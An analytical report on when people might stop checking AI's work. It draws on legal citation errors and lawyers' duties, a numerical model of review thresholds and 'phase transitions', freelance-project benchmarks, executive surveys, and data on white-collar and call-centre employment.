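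Suppose checking a brief's citations takes a lawyer two hours at $300 an hour, or $600 in total. If the only risk were a $3,000 fine, checking would pay only when the chance of a fine was above 20%. But checking would pay at any risk above 0.6% if an invented case could cost the lawyer and client a combined $100,000.

AI would have to be extremely reliable to get below that level. If it invented 1% of its citations and the errors were independent, a brief with 60 citations would have a 45% chance of containing at least one invented citation. To bring that chance below 1%, AI could invent no more than about one citation in 6,000. Legal research tools reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found invented or false material in 17% to 33% of these tools' answers, though newer versions may do better.

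A computer can easily check whether a cited decision exists, and Charlotin has built a tool to do this. Checking whether the decision supports the argument is much harder. In one British immigration case on the list, the tribunal found one fabricated decision and four misrepresented ones.

### Why a lawyer still has to check

In American federal courts, Rule 11 makes lawyers responsible for what they file. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) discusses an October ruling that lawyers must read every authority they rely on and confirm it is valid. The judge linked this to the older duties to represent clients competently and to be honest with the court. The lawyer in the case had broken the rule by citing an invented case, but the judge imposed no penalty. A lawyer can therefore breach the duty even when the error does little harm.

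Lawyers can't pass this responsibility to someone else. In another New York case, a lawyer let other people file papers using the lawyer's court login. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) reports that the court treated this as abandoning a duty that cannot be delegated. Keckley's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities. One of the three, who said the brief had arrived at the last minute, was still found to have broken the rules but did not have to pay the $3,000 penalty.

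These duties cap the time AI can save, as in the earlier example of compulsory review. If a brief takes 20 hours to write by hand and two hours to check, a lawyer's output can rise at most tenfold.

The rules are looser for work that never reaches a court. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, which Vaquill quotes, how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. A firm could reasonably check a reliable tool's summary of a routine lease less closely than a new tool's analysis of a merger. If lawyers stop checking some of AI's work, the first work they stop checking will probably be internal documents and routine contracts.

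Confidentiality and licensing also slow automation. Lawyers have to protect client information, and Midwest Frontier AI warns them against putting it into consumer chatbots whose makers may train on it. Cheong and colleagues found that confidentiality risks, cost, office rules and poor tools all held back adoption among public defenders. Most places allow only licensed lawyers to give legal advice for a fee. *Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research* (2025) lists unauthorised practice and unclear liability for bad advice among the risks of imperfect legal AI. A company that sold AI legal advice without a lawyer could therefore face legal trouble even if the advice was better than most lawyers'.

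People who represent themselves don't need a licence, and many of them already use AI without a lawyer checking its work. They account for 885 of the 1,492 American cases on Charlotin's list, or 59%. Many can't afford a lawyer, so their choice is between unchecked AI and no help. For them, AI may be worth using even at a success rate far too low for a law firm.

### Use, hours and jobs

In *Benchmarking Humans and AI in Contract Drafting* (LegalBenchmarks.ai, September 2025), 97% of lawyers surveyed said they used AI for legal work, and 35% used tools made for lawyers. These figures are weak evidence of how much work AI does, because a lawyer who asks a chatbot one question a month also counts as a user. The survey also covered only 72 legal professionals, and people who answer a survey about AI may be unusually interested in it.

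Vendors often claim more specific savings, but these are hard to check. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is little information on how well widely marketed legal tools perform, and argues for public benchmarks.

The trials and benchmarks also don't measure hours billed, fees or the hiring of junior lawyers and paralegals. Faster research could reduce the need for junior lawyers, but it could also make services cheaper and attract more clients. Gans argues that a forecast would need records of how workers spend their time before and after adopting AI, and measures of the quality of the remaining work. Payroll data alone might not show the change, for example if lawyers worked the same hours but spent more of them on strategy.

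Hourly billing gives law firms a reason to adopt AI slowly. Suppose a firm charges $300 an hour for a ten-hour job. If AI does 60% of the work, the bill falls from $3,000 to $1,200, unless the firm raises its rate. A firm that charges a fixed $3,000 would still collect $3,000 and have six hours free for other work. Salaried in-house lawyers have a similar incentive to save time. So we should expect faster adoption where clients pay fixed fees or companies do their own legal work.

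### How law differs from software

Developers can run a program to see whether it works, but a contract can't be tested that way. Software tests miss many faults, as the maintainers' reviews showed, but they catch many errors with little effort, and an agent can fix these before a person looks at its work. Legal agents can also check their own drafts, though they have to rely on their own judgment of whether a draft is right. Grupen and colleagues found that agents that revised their drafts after checking them passed 1.5 percentage points more tasks on average, a substantial gain when the best model passes 7.1%.

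Mistakes are also harder to undo in legal work than in software. A company can often fix a faulty program within hours, but a lawyer who misses a filing deadline may lose the client's case for good, and can't change a bad clause in a signed contract unless the other side agrees. AI companies also have less legal material to train on, because most contracts and legal advice are confidential, whereas large amounts of code and records of its faults are public.

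AI could still improve quickly at law. Developers can train models against Harvey's detailed criteria even without an automatic test of correctness, and scores on both of the strict legal tests rose quickly in 2026. The larger difference between law and software may be in adoption. A software company can decide on its own to merge unread code into an internal tool, but a law firm can't safely file an unread brief until court rules change.

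### What would show that review is ending?

The clearest evidence would come from firms' time records. If lawyers stopped reviewing some kind of document, the time they spent checking it would fall to near zero while the number of documents kept rising. A careful firm would still check a random sample and track later corrections, complaints and insurance claims. If insurers were willing to cover unchecked AI work for about the same premium as ordinary legal work, that would be strong evidence that firms could afford the errors.

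Looser court rules would be another sign of automation, but at least one set of American rules is getting stricter. UNC Law Library describes an amendment that requires filings to include verification that their authorities exist and are accurately cited. A fall in the number of invented cases that judges report would be ambiguous, because it could result from better tools, more careful lawyers or judges no longer writing about the problem.

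Human review could end sooner where people already have little time for it, as with debt cases in Los Angeles, but the savings there would be small. The court handles up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year at about four minutes each, which adds up to 2,000 hours, or roughly one full-time lawyer's work. If 4% of the judgments are wrong, as in the audit, about 1,200 people a year lose cases that the court should have rejected. The court would gain far more from using AI to catch those errors than from saving the lawyer's time.

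## What would a phase transition in task automation look like, and are there signs of one?

A phase transition would start with a long period in which AI kept improving but people still checked nearly everything it did. Then, within perhaps a year or two, they would stop checking much of it. Economy-wide data up to December 2026 show slower changes, and AI is only one of several possible causes of them.

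The term "phase transition" comes from physics. Ice warmed from −10°C to −1°C stays solid, but another two degrees will melt it. In task automation, a phase transition is a large, fast change in who does the work, caused by a small, smooth change in what AI can do.

The comparison with ice fails because ice consists of identical molecules and so has a single melting point, whereas each task has its own review threshold, above which checking every result is no longer worthwhile. Butter may be a better comparison, because it contains fats with different melting points and softens over a wide range of temperatures. Automation is also harder to reverse than melting, because a firm that has dismissed its reviewers can't quickly get them back if the AI turns out to be worse than expected.

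### One hundred tasks

Suppose AI does 100 kinds of task once each, with the same success rate on all of them. In one case, the review thresholds all lie between 94% and 96%. In the other, they are spread evenly from 60% to 100%. As in the earlier example, each task takes a person an hour to do by hand and 15 minutes to check, and people redo the failures they find. The table shows how many tasks go unchecked and how many hours people spend on the rest.

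| Success rate | Unchecked, thresholds 94–96% | Human hours | Unchecked, thresholds 60–100% | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 35 | 75 | 8.8 |
| 92% | 0 | 33 | 80 | 6.6 |
| 94% | 0 | 31 | 85 | 4.7 |
| 95% | 50 | 15 | 88 | 3.8 |
| 96% | 100 | 0 | 90 | 2.9 |
| 97% | 100 | 0 | 93 | 2.1 |

When the thresholds are close together, four points of progress save only 4 hours, and the next two points save the other 31. When the thresholds are spread out, firms stop checking two or three more tasks with each point, and they have stopped checking most tasks before AI reaches 90%.

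Even the first case might not feel sudden. At the pace found in the MIT study of office work, the best models would need about a year to go from 94% to 96% success. On METR's software tasks, where success on tasks of a given length rises much faster, the same gain would take about two months. Both estimates assume that the fitted curves still hold at these high success rates.

Percentages can also make thresholds look closer together than they are. With a 15-minute check, the threshold is 94% if an uncaught error adds about 5 hours of work, and 99% if it adds 26 hours. Those thresholds are only five points apart, but at the MIT study's pace, AI would take about four and a half years to close that gap, so firms would stop checking the two kinds of task years apart.

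### What could make the change sudden

Many firms use the same few AI models, so a single release can improve results at all of them at once. If a new model raised the success rate from 93% to 97%, all 100 tasks in the first case would pass their thresholds on the day it came out. Shared services also let firms automate tasks even if they could not afford to build their own system. Li and colleagues think the cost of building such systems helps explain why early adoption is concentrated in large firms and standardised tasks.

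Firms could also share evidence. One firm might need months to check enough results to trust an AI system with a task, but an insurer with data from hundreds of firms could establish the error rate much sooner. If the insurer then offered to cover losses from unchecked work, many of its customers might stop checking at about the same time.

Links between tasks could also cause a phase transition. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, observes that doing one task often makes a person better at related ones. It defines a workflow as a cluster of tasks in which this effect is strong. Automating the first few tasks in a workflow adds little or nothing to output, because workers still do some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more, because workers no longer need that practice.

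For example, suppose an analyst spends two hours collecting figures, two hours cleaning them and two hours writing conclusions. The analyst learns what is in the figures by collecting and cleaning them, so handing either step to AI adds two hours to the writing. The job still takes the analyst six hours if AI collects the figures, or if it both collects and cleans them. If AI can write the conclusions too, all six hours become free. Someone tracking the analyst's hours would see no effect from the first two advances and a very large one from the third.

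According to the paper, larger-scale automation could raise output further if machines also learn by doing and can cover more tasks than any one person. This result is theoretical and matters for the economy only if many jobs have such strong links between tasks.

Firms may also reorganise once nobody has to check the work. An AI system might assess an insurance claim in two minutes, but the customer waits until the next morning for a person to approve it. If each check takes 15 minutes, checking 1,000 claims a day would keep about 31 people busy full time. Without the check, the insurer could offer decisions within minutes at any hour and handle twice as many claims just by buying more computing power. Reorganising takes time, though, so it would make the eventual change larger but not necessarily faster.

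### What would smooth it out

Losses from errors and the time needed for checks vary widely, so review thresholds are most likely to be close together within a single trade, where thousands of firms do nearly the same work and face similar losses. Several small transitions at different times are therefore more likely than a single large one.

Firms are also slow to adopt AI for serious work. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms use AI, but shallowly and largely through subscriptions. Their *AI Survey Appendix* reports a median of 118 employees and a median expected AI investment of $35,000 for 2026. A firm at both medians would invest about $300 per employee, which is too little to rebuild a company around unattended AI.

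Regulation can keep people involved in a task after they are no longer technically needed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it might lead AI labs to keep employing people for research even when AI could do the same work at the same cost. Courts similarly keep lawyers involved by requiring them to read what they cite.

Many tasks also depend on information that AI doesn't have. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asks why people still wrote their own emails when the best models could already do software tasks that take people an hour. Most emails take much less time, and AI could write a reasonable one faster than any person. Ho looked at emails received over the previous year, including one about a possible job, a follow-up to an earlier conversation and a request for feedback. To answer them, AI would have needed to know what Ho wanted and things that were never written down.

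Some of this is easy to fix, for instance by giving AI access to a calendar. But AI can't know what people said in a meeting unless someone records it, and recording raises privacy and security problems, and many people would object to it. Models have improved greatly since Ho's article was published in May 2025. Better models may guess missing facts more cleverly or ask for them, but they still can't know what was said in an unrecorded conversation.

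Ho also rejects the idea that an AI able to do every one-second task could do all the work in the economy. You could in principle split any job into tiny pieces, but each piece would need a lot of context from the others, and it would be hard to work out which piece had caused a failure.

Rules and missing information slow automation, but they could also make it more sudden later. Suppose AI becomes good enough at 50 tasks over ten years, but a law requires a person to approve the work. If the government repeals the law, firms could fully automate all 50 tasks at once. The same could happen if a company started recording all of its meetings, which could give AI the information it lacked for many tasks.

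### Signs to look for

The table gives five signs that would help to distinguish gradual change from sudden change.

| Sign | Gradual change | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI's work accepted unchecked | Rises a little each year, starting with low-risk tasks | Stays low, then jumps for many tasks within months |
| Human minutes per finished task | Fall steadily | Level off near the length of a check, then drop close to zero |
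| Output per worker | Grows somewhat faster than before | Multiplies at firms that stop checking |
| Price of finished work | Drifts down | Falls towards the cost of running AI as rivals stop checking |
| Hiring | Slows, especially for beginners | Nearly stops for whole types of job |

The first two measure the change most directly, but firms rarely publish them. The others come later and have more possible causes. A firm that stops checking might keep its prices high until a competitor also stops checking, or keep its staff and take on more work.

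National averages can also hide sudden changes. If 20 trades each stopped checking AI's work within a month, but each in a different year, national figures would rise fairly smoothly. Anyone looking for phase transitions therefore needs figures for each kind of task.

One of the few public figures on work AI does unattended comes from customer support. ETV Bharat's *'Press 1 For A Human'* (2026) cites a report by Cresta, a company that sells AI for customer service. According to the report, AI resolves 9% of support conversations by itself, while 76% involve both AI and people. The 9% is a single measurement, so it doesn't show how fast the share is growing.

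### Freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. It consists of 240 projects from experienced freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video, 3D design and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI succeeds on a project if at least two of three reviewers think a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The index measures the share of projects on which AI succeeds, so work that is 90% finished gets no credit.

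The best AI agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's score is the highest published so far, but the stronger models of autumn 2026 don't have published scores.

This is fast progress. Measured by the odds of success, the gain is nearly five times the best models' one-year gain in the MIT study. But some of it came from changes to the test rather than better models. The budget for running AI rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. The researchers also added a second agent that criticises the work and sends it back for revision. Customers could make the same changes, so these gains are still real.

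At 15.8%, AI still fails on about five projects in six, so clients have good reason to keep checking its work. In the earlier example of a 60-minute task, using AI took longer than doing the work by hand when the success rate was below 25%. The index could therefore rise considerably before anyone stopped reviewing the results.

The models' success rate did not fall as projects got longer, similar to the flat curve in the MIT study. They failed at some work that skilled people do quickly, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. If this continues, AI will become reliable at different kinds of freelance work at different times, which makes a single sudden change less likely.

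The researchers also tried replacing the human reviewers with an AI judge. They adjusted it until its acceptance rate matched the human reviewers' on older models, then tested it on newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human reviewers accepted 6.25% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model itself was crude and misshapen, which a reviewer would notice only by opening the file. A firm that trusted such a judge might stop human review much too early and then have to bring it back.

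In another test, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the group's grading criteria. Even their successors fell short of the standard for an employee in Hong's November test, so AI can evidently do much of a job without finishing it to that standard. We would expect this shortly before a phase transition, but also if partial automation were permanent.

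Freelancers' contracts give a different kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. This suggests that clients are paying people to do more with AI on those projects. The study doesn't show what happened to the price of a fixed piece of work, such as a logo, and it may miss clients who no longer need a freelancer and so never post a project. OpenAI and Upwork also benefit from good news about AI and freelancing.

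### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the survey mentioned earlier, is the broadest evidence on output per worker. It covered nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity. The survey found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but their use averaged only an hour and a half a week.

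The average productivity gain was about 0.29% over three years, according to Business Standard's *AI's productivity promise remains elusive for 90% executives, study finds*. That is far too small for a phase transition across the whole economy, but it doesn't rule out sudden changes at a few firms. The average would be the same if one firm in a hundred had raised its productivity by 29% and the rest gained nothing.

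The effect may also be small because the executives answered the survey between November 2025 and January 2026, before the stronger models of 2026 came out. They may also not know how much time their staff save, especially if staff use that time to do better work or take longer breaks.

Over the following three years, they expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. These figures leave out jobs at new businesses and any jobs that lower prices and new products might create. Employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Neither group expected a sudden replacement of workers, but most people might not foresee a phase transition because so little changes before it.

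The executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues reported much larger gains, averaging 1.8% in 2025, and expected 3.0% in 2026. The two surveys asked different firms about different periods, but a gap this large suggests neither figure is very reliable. Baslandze and colleagues also found that the gains came mainly from innovation and higher demand. A firm can gain in those ways while people still check all of AI's work.

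### Missing white-collar jobs

The United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace, according to an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). It has about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that firms were hiring fewer people, not laying more off.

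Entry-level opportunities seem to have shrunk most where AI is common. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings for entry-level work was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed across the wider economy. This is better evidence for an effect of AI than the total shortfall, because it compares industries that use AI to different degrees. But those industries may also differ in other ways, such as how many people they hired during the pandemic.

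The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes of the shortfall. AI is also an unlikely cause of the early decline, because GPT-4 came out only a month before April 2023 and had a time horizon of about four minutes. AI could still have prolonged the decline. The size of the shortfall also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

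More recent figures are mixed. Richter (2026), in *Where Are the Jobs?*, reports that American professional and business services, which include law, accounting and much of the technology industry, gained 197,000 jobs in the year to November 2026. The information sector, which includes software publishing, lost 109,000 and was back at its 2015 level. Richter blames both AI and earlier over-hiring for the fall, but notes that many of these workers now do similar jobs at workplaces classified in another sector.

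*White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that openings in October rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. One month's figures are noisy, and openings don't always lead to hires. The overall hiring rate stayed at 3.4% and the layoff rate at 1%, near its record low. If firms had suddenly stopped needing people for many office tasks, we would expect openings to fall and, probably, layoffs to rise.

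### Call centres

Call centres are one of the likelier places for an early transition because their work is repetitive and many firms do it in similar ways. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts global call centre employment at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters. Before that, it had not fallen year on year at any point from 2009 onward. This is a clear break in the trend, but the decline is gradual, at roughly 2% a year.

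The decline began in rich countries as generative AI spread, which is consistent with automation, but offshoring could also have caused it. Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that overseas call centre employment was still growing fast. But moving jobs abroad would lower the measured global total only if the count missed some of the new jobs. Customers may also be using websites and apps for things they used to call about, which need not involve the kind of AI discussed here.

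The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing in the Philippines is still expanding, with about 1.9 million workers in 2025. The industry includes IT and other office services, so it could grow even if its call centres shrank. Cheaper service might also lead companies to offer more of it.

Customers' preference for human support, which 82% of consumers expressed in a survey cited by ETV Bharat, could slow the change. Companies are keeping their chatbots anyway and hiring people for harder conversations. They are also creating jobs supervising AI agents and reviewing their work. Those jobs suggest that AI has not yet passed the review threshold for much of customer support, and they would be among the first to disappear if it did.
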